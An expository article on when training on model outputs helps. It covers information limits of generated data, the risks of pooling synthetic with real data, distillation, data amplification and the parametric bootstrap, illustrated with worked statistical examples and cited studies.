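# When training on model outputs helps: what the theory of resampling, imputation and data augmentation shows

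## What is training on model outputs, and what counts as help?

Training on model outputs means fitting a model, or estimating some quantity, from data that a fitted model produced. The model that produces the data is the generator, and the model or estimator that trains on the data is the learner. The examples or labels that the generator produces are called generated data, or synthetic data. For example, a large image classifier (the generator) might label a million photographs, which are then used to train a phone-sized classifier (the learner). Sometimes the generator and learner are the same model.

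Statisticians were using model outputs as data decades before large language models existed. They simulated datasets from a fitted curve to find out how far off the curve might be, and they filled gaps in surveys with values drawn from a model. The practice is now routine in machine learning. Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, write that synthetic data is used throughout the training of large language models. They consider it fairly well established that synthetic data is useful in post-training, where developers teach a model to follow instructions. They say its effects are poorly understood in pre-training, the earlier and larger stage in which a model learns to predict text. Distillation, in which a learner imitates a generator's predictions, is also widely used. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical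 Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, find it in computer vision, language processing, scientific modelling and the deployment of large general-purpose models.

It is a little odd that training on a generator's outputs works, because those outputs can contain no information about the world that did not first go into the generator. Whether they can still help depends on what "help" means, so we need to define some terms.

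### Error and information

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown number. Suppose a trial tests a blood-pressure drug on 25 patients, whose changes in blood pressure scatter around the true average effect with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of the 25 changes is an estimator of that effect.

Bias is the difference between an estimator's average, taken over all the datasets one might have collected, and the true value. If the pressure cuff overstates every drop by 2 points, the trial's average has a bias of 2. Variance measures how much the estimate changes from one dataset to the next. For an average of 25 patients it is 10²/25 = 4, so chance alone typically puts the trial's average off by about 2 points. Mean squared error is the average squared distance from the true value, and it equals the squared bias plus the variance. With the faulty cuff,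 it is 4 + 4 = 8.

Fisher information measures how precisely a dataset can determine an unknown parameter. Write L(θ) for the probability or probability density of the data as a function of the parameter θ. The Fisher information is −E[∂² log L(θ)/∂θ²], the expected sharpness of the peak in log L. A sharp peak leaves few plausible values of θ. In the drug trial, with a sound cuff and 25 patients, the information about the effect is 25/10² = 0.25. Its inverse, 4, is the smallest variance that any unbiased estimator can reach. With 100 patients, the information rises to 1 and the smallest variance falls to 1.

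Regularisation pulls a fit toward simpler or smaller answers, which adds some bias but reduces variance. Suppose the analyst multiplies the trial's average by 0.7. If the true effect is 3 points, the bias is −0.9 and the variance is 0.49 × 4 = 1.96, so the mean squared error is 2.77, well below the original average's 4. If the true effect is 10 points, the bias is −3 and the error rises to 10.96. Multiplying by 0.7 adds no patients to the trial, so any gain comes from correctly assuming that the effect is small. Ridge regression applies the same assumption to many coefficients at once by penalising their squared size.

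### Where the practices came from

Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed a way to learn how an estimator behaves without collecting more data. The method draws artificial samples with replacement from the existing data, recomputes the estimate on each, and looks at the spread of the results. A remark near the end of the article describes the parametric bootstrap, which instead draws the artificial samples from a fitted model, such as a normal distribution with the estimated mean and variance.

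Multiple imputation began as a way to handle missing incomes in a US government survey, according to *2.1 Historic overview*, a section of an online textbook by the statistician Stef van Buuren. In 1977 Fritz Scheuren, who was working on a joint project of the Social Security Administration and the Census Bureau, noticed that the bureau's method of filling gaps gave no proper way to calculate the variance, and asked Donald Rubin what to do instead. Rubin suggested filling the gaps several times with random draws (five times might be enough) and studying how the results varied. He developed the idea in a 1978 paper, and a 1987 book gave the formulas for combining the analyses.

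Data augmentation adds altered copies of real examples to a training set. Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, describe rotating square photographs in 90-degree steps, so that each can appear in four orientations and a classifier cannot tie "sky" to the top of the picture. They define a synthetic distribution as any function that takes a dataset and returns a probability distribution to draw from, which covers both data augmentation and the bootstrap. The definition doesn't require realism, so it includes unrealistic examples such as upside-down photographs.

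In *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) trace self-distillation back to model compression. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil trained compact models to imitate large ensembles, which average the predictions of many models, in order to save computing. By 2018 researchers were retraining models on their own predictions while keeping the same size and architecture. Dang and colleagues note that the retrained model can beat the original but can also do substantially worse.

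A synthetic-data pipeline combines several such steps. A generator writes examples, a filter or checker may discard some of them, and a learner trains on the rest, often alongside real data. According to Abdel-Azim and colleagues, synthetic data began as a privacy measure. An agency that could not publish its records would instead publish artificial ones with similar statistical properties. The aim was to come close to the real data, and researchers hoped to improve on it only later, when generators were better.

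### What "help" can mean

A researcher who reports that generated data helped may mean that the learner gained **more information about the world**. In the drug trial, recruiting 75 more patients provides such a gain, raising the Fisher information from 0.25 to 1. A pipeline is closed if everything after the first fit depends only on the original data and random numbers. A closed pipeline cannot provide this gain, as Dale and colleagues prove for Fisher information. The gain requires an external signal, which is anything that carries information about the target beyond the original data, such as new labels or a program that checks proofs.

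Or the researcher may mean **a better estimate from the same information**. Multiplying the trial's average by 0.7 was a gain of this sort when the true effect was 3 points. A flexible neural network trained on a few thousand examples usually falls far short of the best possible use of them, and generated data can close some of that gap by acting as a regulariser. In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) define success in roughly these terms, saying that adding generated data should lower the learner's error on the target population or, when the goal is to estimate a quantity, the mean squared error. They also point out that researchers can test a prediction model on real examples held out of training, but can't test an estimate of a drug's effect this way because the true effect is unknown.

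Finally, training on model outputs can give **a more accurate statement of uncertainty**. The parametric bootstrap leaves the drug estimate unchanged and adds an error bar. The goal of multiple imputation is likewise valid inference, van Buuren (2007) writes in *Multiple imputation of discrete and continuous data by fully conditional specification*, and this requires filled-in values that preserve both the structure of the data and the uncertainty about that structure.

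Mixing these up can make an estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose the drug company fits a normal curve to its 25 patients, keeping the standard deviation at 10, draws 75 artificial patients from it, and analyses all 100 as if they were real. The usual formula gives a variance of 10²/100 = 1. But the artificial patients scatter around the average of the 25 real ones, so their average includes the error in the real average, which has variance 10²/25 = 4, plus a new error with variance 10²/75 ≈ 1.33. Because the artificial patients make up three quarters of the sample, the true variance of the combined average is 4 + 0.75² × 1.33 = 4.75. The estimate has become slightly worse, while its reported standard error has fallen from 2 to 1. The reported 95% interval contains the true effect only about 63% of the time.

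Some researchers have proposed something similar for clinical trials that recruited too few patients. They want to generate extra patients using a model fitted to those the trial did recruit. Kulynych and colleagues object that the standard analysis then gives no guarantee that its intervals or significance tests are valid, and the arithmetic above supports their objection. The proponents cite replication studies on completed trials, but these cannot settle whether the analysis is valid for a trial that really has fallen short, because there is no full dataset to compare against.

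### Random samples and average predictions

A generator can hand over its best guess or a random draw. *3.1 How to generate multiple imputations*, from van Buuren's textbook, has a homely example. A Mr. Whiteside recorded the weekly gas consumption of a house in south-east England, along with the outside temperature. Suppose the figure for one week at 5 °C is missing. The fitted line, 5.49 − 0.29 × temperature, gives 4.04 thousand cubic feet. That is the average prediction. To get a sample instead, one adds random noise with the standard deviation of the real readings around the line, 0.86, and might end up with 3.3 or 4.9. (A careful imputer would also vary the line itself, since the data only estimate it.)

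The average prediction is the better guess at the missing number. It makes for worse data. Fill many gaps this way and every filled-in point sits exactly on the line, so the house looks more predictable than it is. van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, measured the damage in a simulation. Each run took 1,000 cases, deleted half of the outcome values at random, and filled them in from a regression on two predictors. These are the averages over 200 runs in a population where the predictors explained only about a quarter of the outcome's variance:

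| Quantity | Complete data | Filled with average predictions | Filled with random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the outcome | 1.04 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Share of cases above the original 90th percentile | 10.0% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Correlation with the first predictor | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Slope on the first predictor | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mean squared error of the filled-in values | – | 0.40 | 0.80 |

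Random draws have twice the squared error of average predictions because the real value contains noise that nobody can recover, and the draw adds independent noise of the same size. But draws preserve the spread of the data, whereas average predictions remove nearly half of the extreme cases and raise a correlation from 0.48 to 0.60. Average values also understate the spread in the drug trial, where adding 75 copies of the average patient leaves the estimate unchanged but reduces its apparent standard error from 2 to about 0.5.

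The slope was preserved either way, though, and that row of the table matters most for machine learning. A slope describes how the average outcome changes with the inputs. A learner that needs only averages can therefore train on them without losing anything, and it avoids the sampling noise. This is the usual situation in distillation. Fang and colleagues describe a classifier that assigns a picture probabilities of 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. A learner could train on a single label drawn from those probabilities, which would be "cat" 72% of the time, or on the four probabilities directly. Both give the same target on average, but the probabilities avoid the sampling noise of the single label, which is either 0 or 1 for "cat" and so varies around 0.72 with a variance of 0.72 × 0.28 ≈ 0.20.

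Aditya Menon and colleagues made this argument for distillation in 2021. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) traces it to the law of total variance. Under this law, the variance of a label equals the variance of its average given the input, plus the average of the variance that remains around it. Training on the true class probabilities removes the second term. A real generator only has estimates of those probabilities, and any error in them biases the learner. The best generator for distillation is therefore the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, which, as Fang and colleagues report from the same work, need not be the most accurate classifier.

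A language model computes probabilities for the next word, but generated text usually enters a training set as a single sampled document, which contains sampling noise. This noise can accumulate when models are repeatedly trained on such samples. That is one way model collapse happens, where models lose accuracy or variety with each round of retraining.

### The generator's own training data

Kulynych and colleagues classify generators by the data used to fit them. In what they call bootstrapped augmentation, the developer fits the generator to the same dataset that the learner will use. If that dataset has few patients from some group, the generator models the group from those few patients, and sampling a thousand more from it does not make that model more accurate. The extra data may still smooth the learner's decision boundaries. In the studies they cite, bootstrapped augmentation performed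 about as well as, or at most modestly better than, much simpler remedies such as duplicating the rare cases.

A generator trained on other data can give the learner information it lacks. In a medical-imaging study, Ktena and colleagues trained image generators on outside collections that included unlabelled scans from the setting where the classifier would run. Classifiers trained on a mix of real and generated images performed more consistently across demographic groups and generalised better to new clinical sites. The unlabelled scans contained real information about those sites, which the classifiers received through the generated images.

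The two cases can be hard to tell apart. Rotated photographs come entirely from the learner's own dataset, but the knowledge that a cat on its side is still a cat comes from the person who chose the rotation. Conversely, a third party's generator may have trained on some of the records that the learner already holds. Dale and colleagues warn that anyone who adds generated data to real data needs to know how much real data the generator was trained on, and how much of it overlaps with their own. This is very hard to find out for a language model trained on a large part of the public web.

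## Can samples from a fitted model add information to the data it was fitted on?

Samples from a fitted model cannot add information to the data it was fitted on, as long as they depend only on that data and on random numbers. Given the data, the truth about the world has no further effect on the samples, so they cannot reveal any more of it. Dale and colleagues give a short proof for Fisher information, and the data processing inequality is a more general version from information theory. Neither result rules out a better estimate from the same information.

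### The proof for Fisher information

Let X be a set of n real observations whose distribution depends on an unknown parameter θ. An analyst fits a generator to X and draws samples S from it.

1. The real data have probability p(X | θ).
2. The generator produces S from X and random numbers. So S has some probability q(S | X), and θ does not appear in q.
3. The probability of getting both X and S is the product L(θ) = p(X | θ) × q(S | X).
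4. Taking logarithms gives log L(θ) = log p(X | θ) + log q(S | X).
5. Differentiating twice with respect to θ removes the last term, which is constant in θ.
6. Fisher information is minus the expected value of what remains, so I(X, S) = I(X).

This holds for any generator, good or bad, from a normal curve to a neural network with a billion weights, and for any number of samples. Step 3 also shows that a maximum-likelihood fit that accounts for where S came from gives the same answer as a fit to X alone, because multiplying a likelihood by a constant does not move its peak.

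Sometimes a person receives S without X, for example when a hospital publishes artificial records to protect its patients. Fisher information obeys a chain rule, I(X, S) = I(S) + I(X | S), where I(X | S) is the information X adds for someone who already has S. Since I(X, S) equals I(X) and I(X | S) cannot be negative, I(S) ≤ I(X). A million artificial records built from 500 patients' records therefore contain at most as much information as the original 500. They could contain none, as in Dale and colleagues' example of a procedure that ignores X and always draws from a standard normal distribution.

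Bayesian updating is similar. If an analyst updates a prior using X, draws samples from the posterior, and then updates on those samples knowing where they came from, the posterior does not change. An analyst who treats the samples as new observations can make the posterior as narrow as they like. Dale and colleagues warn that this is tempting when real data are expensive and samples are nearly free.

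### The data processing inequality

Fisher information describes precision near a single value of θ and requires a differentiable likelihood. Mutual information doesn't require derivatives. It treats θ as random and measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about θ: MI(θ; X) = H(θ) − H(θ | X), where H is entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, in bits. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) state that no processing of X, deterministic or random, can increase this quantity.

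*On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) has a compact proof. The variables form a Markov chain θ → X → S, which means that S depends on θ only through X. The chain rule splits the information in the pair (X, S) in two ways:

- MI(θ; X, S) = MI(θ; X) + MI(θ; S | X)
- MI(θ; X, S) = MI(θ; S) + MI(θ; X | S)

Given X, the samples add no information about θ, so MI(θ; S | X) = 0. The first line then gives MI(θ; X, S) = MI(θ; X), the counterpart of the Fisher result. Mutual information is never negative, so the second line gives MI(θ; S) ≤ MI(θ; X). *The Design of Global Correlation Quantifiers and Continuous Notions of Statistical Sufficiency* (2019) derives the same inequality for continuous variables. The two sides are equal only when S is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps all the information in X about θ.

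### Pooling real and generated data

The arithmetic for the drug trial's artificial patients also shows how the damage depends on the number of generated draws. Suppose an analyst has 100 real draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance 1. Their average, x̄, has variance 1/100 = 0.010. The analyst fits a normal distribution with mean x̄ and variance 1, draws 100 more values from it, and averages all 200.

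The average of the generated values is x̄ + e, where e is new sampling noise with variance 0.010. The pooled average is therefore x̄ + e/2, and its variance is 0.010 + 0.010/4 = 0.0125. The usual formula for 200 independent draws gives 1/200 = 0.005. If the analyst keeps only the generated draws, the variance of their average is 0.010 + 0.010 = 0.020.

The real draws carry Fisher information of 100 about μ and the generated draws carry 50, but the two together carry only 100, because the information in the generated draws was already in the real ones. The same holds for mutual information. If μ itself came from a standard normal distribution, the real draws carry 3.33 bits about it, the generated draws 2.84 bits, and both together 3.33 bits.

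With n real and n_s generated draws, the pooled average is x̄ + e × n_s/(n + n_s), and e has variance 1/n_s. Pooling therefore adds a variance of n_s/(n + n_s)². The derivative of this expression with respect to n_s is (n − n_s)/(n + n_s)³, which is zero when n_s = n. At that peak the added variance is 1/(4n), a quarter of the original. Here is how it goes for n = 100:

| Generated draws | True variance of pooled average | Variance from the usual formula | How often the reported 95% interval contains μ | Variance using generated draws alone |
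|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 95% | – |
| 25 | 0.0116 | 0.0080 | 90% | 0.0500 |
| 100 | 0.0125 | 0.0050 | 78% | 0.0200 |
| 400 | 0.0116 | 0.0020 | 58% | 0.0125 |
| 9,900 | 0.0101 | 0.0001 | 15% | 0.0101 |

As the number of generated draws grows, e shrinks towards zero and the pooled average approaches x̄, so the added variance vanishes. An analyst who adds 9,900 generated draws therefore gets almost exactly the original estimate, but with an error bar ten times too small.

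### Training on generated data alone

The doubling from 0.010 to 0.020 is an example of a general rule, which Awan and Cai (2020), in *One Step to Efficient Synthetic Data*, prove for a wide class of parametric models. An efficient estimator is one whose variance, in large samples, reaches the minimum that Fisher information allows. Suppose the generator comes from an efficient estimate θ̂_X, and the learner applies the same estimator to n generated draws and gets θ̂_Z. The learner's error has two parts:

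θ̂_Z − θ = (θ̂_X − θ) + (θ̂_Z − θ̂_X)

The first bracket is the sampling error of the real data, and the second is the sampling error of the generated data around the fitted model. The two errors are about the same size, and in large samples they are independent, so the variance doubles. This halves the learner's effective sample size.

Collecting more real data shrinks both errors but leaves the ratio at two. Awan and Cai also prove that the generated dataset never becomes statistically indistinguishable from a real one, however large n gets. They checked this on the Burr distribution, a model for incomes, with a standard test of whether a sample fits the true distribution. The test should reject 5% of real samples, but it rejected about 15% of the generated ones, whether they contained 100, 1,000 or 10,000 draws.

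One remedy is to draw more samples than there were real observations, since the error added by sampling from the model shrinks with the number of draws. In the simulations reported in *GLM Inference with AI-Generated Synthetic Data Using Misspecified Linear Regression* (2025), 200 generated records gave a visibly larger standard error than the original fit, while 5,000 gave nearly the same one.

Awan and Cai's own correction needs no extra draws in the final dataset. They generate a trial dataset, refit the model to it, and measure how far the new estimate θ̂_Z is from the original estimate θ̂_X. Then they move the parameter the same distance from θ̂_X in the opposite direction, to θ* = 2θ̂_X − θ̂_Z, and generate again with the same random numbers. Suppose the real data average 3.00 and the trial dataset averages 3.10 because its random numbers were high by chance. The new parameter is 2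 × 3.00 − 3.10 = 2.90. The same random numbers again add 0.10, so the final dataset averages 3.00. The correction is exact for a normal mean, and for other models the remaining gap shrinks faster than 1/√n. On the Burr distribution, the test rejected about 5% of the corrected datasets, as it should. The correction reduces the variance to that of the original estimate, which is the lowest the theorem allows.

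All of this assumes an efficiently fitted generator, and neural networks can be much worse. *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (Decruyenaere et al., 2023) examines a correction for estimates made from m records generated by a model of n real ones. The correction multiplies the reported standard error by √(1 + m/n) because, as above, the true variance is 1/n + 1/m and the reported one is 1/m. The researchers treated 45,222 census records as a population, took samples of 5,000, generated 5,000 artificial records from each, and computed 95% intervals for the average age. With m = n, theory predicts that uncorrected intervals will contain the true average about 83% of the time. Intervals from a conventional statistical generator contained it 83.5% of the time, and the correction raised this to 95%. For CTGAN, a neural network designed for tables, the correction raised coverage from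 12% to only 13%.

The correction assumes that errors shrink like 1/√n, which means ten times as much real data makes them about 3.2 times smaller. Errors in estimates from CTGAN's data often shrank more slowly. In one simulation, the standard error of the estimated share of patients receiving a therapy shrank like n^−0.19, so ten times as much real data would make it only about 1.5 times smaller.

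### Gains from outside information

The proof does not hold when there is an external signal, such as a person rejecting the generator's false answers, because q then depends on θ and the last term in step 5 no longer drops out.

Knowledge of how the data were produced is a subtler case. Dale and colleagues imagine a series of coin tosses in which the recording mechanism drops every second head. If the record shows 30 heads and 60 tails, the obvious estimate of the chance of heads is one third. An analyst who knows about the fault can add a copy of every head, which gives 60 of each and an estimate of one half. The copies depend only on the recorded data, so they add no Fisher information. The 90 recorded tosses were already enough to reach the estimate of one half, but only for someone who knew how the mechanism worked. That person could also have included the fault in the likelihood and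 reached the same estimate without copies. Copying the heads lets the analyst apply that knowledge while still using a standard formula that doesn't account for the fault.

### Gains from useful bias

The Cramér–Rao bound is the lower limit of 1/I(θ) on the variance of an unbiased estimator. Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* that no unbiased estimator can have a variance below the limit set by the real data, however many generated samples it uses.

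For an estimator with bias b(θ), the lower limit on mean squared error is (1 + b′(θ))²/I(θ) + b(θ)², where b′ is the derivative of b. Shrinking estimates towards some value, as when the drug trial's average is multiplied by 0.7, makes b′ negative, so the first term is smaller than 1/I(θ). When θ is near that value, b is also small, and the total can fall below the limit for unbiased estimators even though I(θ) has not changed.

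Even samples that carry no information about μ can produce this gain. Suppose we add 25 draws from a standard normal distribution to the same 100 real draws. The pooled average is 0.8 times the real average plus 0.2 times the generated one. Its variance is 0.64 × 0.010 + 0.04 × 0.040 = 0.0080 and its bias is −0.2μ, so its mean squared error is 0.0080 + 0.04μ². The real data alone give an error of 0.010. Pooling lowers this to 0.0084 if μ is 0.1 but raises it to 0.018 if μ is 0.5. It reduces the error only when μ is within about 0.22 of zero.

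Here the analyst had to guess that μ was near zero, but such a guess isn't always necessary. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein showed that when estimating the means of three or more normal distributions together, a suitable amount of shrinkage lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true means are.

When a model is too complex for the available data, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Catalytic Priors*, fit a simpler model to the same data, draw samples from it, and add them to the real data at a reduced weight. In linear regression, according to *Synthetic Priors* (2026), this amounts to ridge regression that pulls the coefficients towards those of the simpler model instead of towards zero. The samples contain no outside knowledge, but they help if the simpler model is roughly right.

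Neural generators have biases of their own, such as a preference for smooth distributions, which can make estimates from their output more accurate than estimates from the training data. Huang, Harris and colleagues measured this benefit in a molecular simulation that tracks how an energy gap fluctuates over time. They trained a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulation. Statistics computed from its output were as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of simulation. The error stopped falling after about 4 nanoseconds of generated data.

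They explain the plateau by splitting the error into three parts: noise from drawing a finite number of samples, variation in the fitted generator, and the generator's bias. More samples remove only the noise. If the generator simply resampled the real data, the error would level off at that of the real data, so they attribute the improvement to smoothing. But the range of 0.25 to 0.50 comes from four generators trained on the same 0.1 nanoseconds of simulation, and a different stretch might give a different multiple.

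### Gains for learners that waste information

Generated data can also help a learner that makes poor use of the real data. Suppose the 100 real draws come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and an analyst who doesn't know the mean wants to estimate the share of the population above 2, which is 2.3%. Counting the real draws above 2 gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the analyst instead fits the mean, generates a million draws from the fitted model and counts those above 2, the standard error is about 0.5 points. The analyst would need roughly 750 real draws to do as well by counting.

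The million draws added no information, because the analyst could have calculated the answer directly from the fitted mean. Counting discards most of the information in the data because it treats 1.9 the same as −3. The fitted model uses the exact value of every observation, along with the assumption that the population is normal with variance 1. If that assumption is wrong, every generated draw will reflect the error.

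Particle physicists call this effect amplification. They train generators on simulated particle collisions, known as events, and want to use the output in place of further simulation, which takes much more computing. *GANplifying Event Samples* (Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2020) showed in simple examples that generated events can describe the true distribution more precisely than the training sample does. *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) gives figures for a generator trained on 100 events. The first 100 generated events were worth as much as 100 real ones, the next 900 were worth only another 100, and the full output was worth less than 300. Fitting the correct formula to the training events amplified them by a factor of five.

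Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, attribute amplification to the smoothness that neural networks impose. For example, if ten points are scattered around a parabola, a fitted parabola locates the minimum far better than the lowest point does. But if the final analysis already fits a parabola, they expect no benefit from training a generator on the points first and fitting its output instead. They also advise against amplifying real measurements, which may contain features too fine to learn from the training data. *An information theoretic limit to data amplification* (2024) finds that a generator can produce more events than it trained on while the information content stays the same. Diefenbacher and colleagues explain that this increase in events comes with coarser resolution.

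The benefit is also hard to reflect in a published error bar. *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics* (2020) constructs an analysis that needlessly discards half of its events. Giving it many generated events makes up for the loss, and a physicist can safely report a gain of a factor of two because the flaw is known in advance. In a realistic analysis, physicists don't know the factor beforehand, so they can't say how much smaller the error bar should be.

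Axelrod, Garg and colleagues (2019) asked in *Sample Amplification* how far someone can enlarge a dataset before a checker notices. The checker knows the true distribution but has not seen the original data. For n draws from a normal distribution in d dimensions with a known covariance, the limit is n/√d extra draws, up to a constant factor. Enlarging the dataset this much is possible even when n is too small to learn the distribution. The researchers state that the extra draws add no information, but suggest that the larger dataset might suit common algorithms that use data inefficiently.

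Limits on computing can have the same effect. The product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, so printing them next to the product adds no information by either measure, but it adds a great deal for a learner that cannot factor large numbers. A generator that has done the factoring can therefore provide useful training data without any new facts. Shannon's theory ignores the amount of computing required, and researchers have proposed other measures, such as epiplexity, for what a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

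## What does the parametric bootstrap learn from simulated data?

An analyst uses the parametric bootstrap to learn how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth, and in which direction. The simulated data come from a fitted model whose parameters the analyst knows exactly, so the analyst can run the estimator on them and measure its errors. The simulated data do not enlarge the real sample. The method works when the estimator's errors on simulated data resemble its errors on real data.

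### The procedure

Ferrando, Wang and Sheldon (2020), in *Parametric Bootstrap for Differentially Private Confidence Intervals*, set out the algorithm:

1. Fit the model to the n real observations.
2. Simulate n new observations from the fitted model.
3. Apply the same estimator to the simulated observations. Call the result a refit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, where B might be 1,000.

The standard deviation of the refits estimates the standard error of the original fit. The average of the refits minus the original fit estimates its bias. The percentiles of the refits give a confidence interval.

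Suppose ten measurements come from a normal distribution with a true variance of 1. An analyst who knows neither the mean nor the variance estimates the variance by adding up the squared deviations from the sample average and dividing by 10. Suppose the estimate is 0.90, which is what this formula gives on average. The analyst then simulates ten values from a normal distribution with variance 0.90, applies the same formula, and repeats this many times. The refits average 0.81 and have a standard deviation of 0.38, so the estimated bias is −0.09 and the estimated standard error is 0.38. The true values are −0.10 and 0.42.

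Each simulated dataset has ten values because the analyst wants to know how the formula behaves on ten values. With a thousand values, the refits would barely vary, but their small spread would reflect the precision of an experiment much larger than the real one.

A larger B removes only simulation noise. As B grows, the average of the refits settles at 0.9 times the fit, whatever the fit is. The average is typically about 0.012 away from that value with 1,000 refits, and about 0.0004 away with a million. If the ten real measurements had given a fit of 0.50, the estimated standard error would settle at 0.21, half the true value, however large B was.

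There are several ways to turn refits into an interval, and in small samples the choice matters. Here is how three common 95% intervals perform on the variance example when B is very large:

| Interval | Method | Result when the fit is 0.90 | How often it contains the true variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | Take the middle 95% of the refits | 0.24 to 1.71 | 81% |
| Pivotal | Subtract the middle 95% of the errors (refit minus fit) from the fit | 0.09 to 1.56 | 76% |
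| Studentised | As above, but measure each error in units of its own estimated standard error | 0.47 to 3.33 | 95% |

The errors here scale with the variance. A sample that makes the fitted variance too low also makes the error bar too small, so the percentile and pivotal intervals often end below the true variance. The studentised interval divides out this dependence. With 100 measurements instead of ten, even the pivotal interval contains the true variance about 93% of the time.

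The bootstrap is most useful when no formula for the error exists, or when the usual formula leaves out a source of error. Ferrando and colleagues apply it to differential privacy, in which an agency adds random noise to a statistic so that nobody can tell whether any one person's record was changed. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question and half say yes. Sampling error has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A strict privacy setting (ε = 0.1) adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 points, so the combined standard deviation is about 15. A large-sample formula that treats the privacy noise as negligible would give 5. The bootstrap adds fresh privacy noise to every simulated survey, so the refits have the full standard deviation of about 15 points. The bootstrap also doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee in this case, because only the first step uses the real records.

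### When simulated errors match real ones

The fitted model must be close enough to the truth, and how close depends on the estimator. Suppose an analyst fits a normal distribution to measurements that come from a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values. Simulating from the fitted normal still works well for estimating the standard error of the mean, which depends only on the variance and the sample size. The standard error of the sample variance also depends on how often extreme values occur. In large samples, the normal simulation gives a standard error for the variance that is only 63% as large as it should be, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true variance about 78% of the time. More data doesn't correct this, because the fitted distribution is still normal.

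Even with the right model, the fitted parameter is slightly off. The bootstrap measures errors at the fitted value and applies them at the true one, so it works only if the distribution of errors is nearly the same at both. Rudolf Beran made this condition precise in 1997. Let H_n(θ) be the distribution of √n × (estimate − truth) when the true parameter is θ. A fit to n observations usually misses θ by an amount of order 1/√n, so Beran considered parameters θ + h_n/√n, where h_n is any convergent sequence. The estimator is asymptotically equivariant if H_n(θ + h_n/√n) converges to the same limit H(θ) for every such sequence.

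As Ferrando and colleagues recount, this property guarantees that the parametric bootstrap is consistent, meaning that the simulated distribution of errors approaches the true one as the sample grows. The guarantee assumes that the fit converges at the usual rate and that H(θ) is continuous. Under fairly general conditions the converse also holds, so the bootstrap fails at exactly those parameter values where equivariance fails. The variance estimate satisfies equivariance because, although its errors grow in proportion to the variance, a change of order 1/√n in the variance changes them by a fraction that vanishes as n grows.

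*Bootstrapping not under the null?* (Derumigny, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem for hypothesis tests. The theorem requires the estimator's errors and the random variation in the data both to keep the same limiting distribution under shifts in the parameter of order 1/√n. Statisticians call an estimator with this stability regular, and the paper describes regularity as a form of local robustness. If the stability holds for every sequence of parameters that converges to the truth, however slowly, the estimator needs only to be consistent.

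The same paper shows that carelessly combining two valid methods can ruin a test. Suppose an analyst tests whether data are normal by measuring their distance from the best-fitting normal curve. Simulating from that curve, refitting, and measuring the distance each time shows how large a distance chance can produce. An analyst who resamples the real data instead must subtract the original misfit from each simulated one, because the resampled data also contain it. But if the analyst simulates from the normal curve and still subtracts the original misfit, that misfit enters every simulated distance, so the threshold for rejecting normality rises as the data get further from normal. Derumigny and colleagues prove, for a general class of tests, that the chance of detecting a real departure then falls to zero as the sample grows.

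### Boundaries, steps and high dimensions

*Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (2025) gives a simple example in which the bootstrap fails. Suppose a mean cannot be negative, such as the average amount of a pollutant in water, but noise can make individual readings negative. The natural estimate is the sample average or zero, whichever is larger. If the true mean is zero and each reading has variance 1, half of all samples give an estimate of exactly zero and the other half give one that is too high.

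Suppose 100 readings average 0.10, which is one standard error above zero. If we simulate from a normal distribution with mean 0.10, only 16% of the refits are at zero, and half fall below the original fit. Judging by the simulation, then, the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Collecting 10,000 readings doesn't change this, because a typical positive average is then about 0.01, which is again one standard error above zero. This violates Beran's condition, because the errors are distributed differently when the true mean is zero than when it is one standard error away.

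*Inference under random limit bootstrap measures* (2019) finds similar behaviour in regressions that predict financial returns. When a parameter is on the boundary, the bootstrap distribution can stay random however large the sample is, although specially designed schemes can remove this randomness. The problem arises only near the boundary. If the true mean were 0.5, with 100 readings it would be five standard errors from zero, and the boundary would hardly matter.

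Ordinary resampling, which redraws the real observations with replacement, also fails at the boundary, according to *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018). It fails too for the largest value in a sample, the usual estimate of the upper end of a uniform distribution. About 63% of resampled datasets contain the largest real observation, so their maximum equals the original one, but two independent samples from a continuous distribution would almost never share a maximum. The parametric bootstrap avoids this problem if the distribution is uniform, because it draws new values between zero and the fitted upper end.

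A fitted model can reproduce the data well and still have the wrong local shape. The Grenander estimator assumes only that a probability density never rises as values increase, as with waiting times when short waits are the most common. Its fit is a descending staircase, and its error at a point shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data. Sen, Banerjee and Woodroofe (2010), in *Inconsistency of Bootstrap*, found that the bootstrap is inconsistent here whether it resamples the data or simulates from the fitted staircase. The second failure surprised them more, because the staircase, unlike the raw data, has a proper density. Their argument that the bootstrap distribution does not converge as the sample grows relies on simulations for one step.

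The size of the estimator's error depends on how steeply the true density falls at that point. A staircase is flat almost everywhere, so it does not reproduce that slope. Sen and colleagues proved that simulating from a smoothed version of the staircase and drawing simulated datasets much smaller than the original both work.

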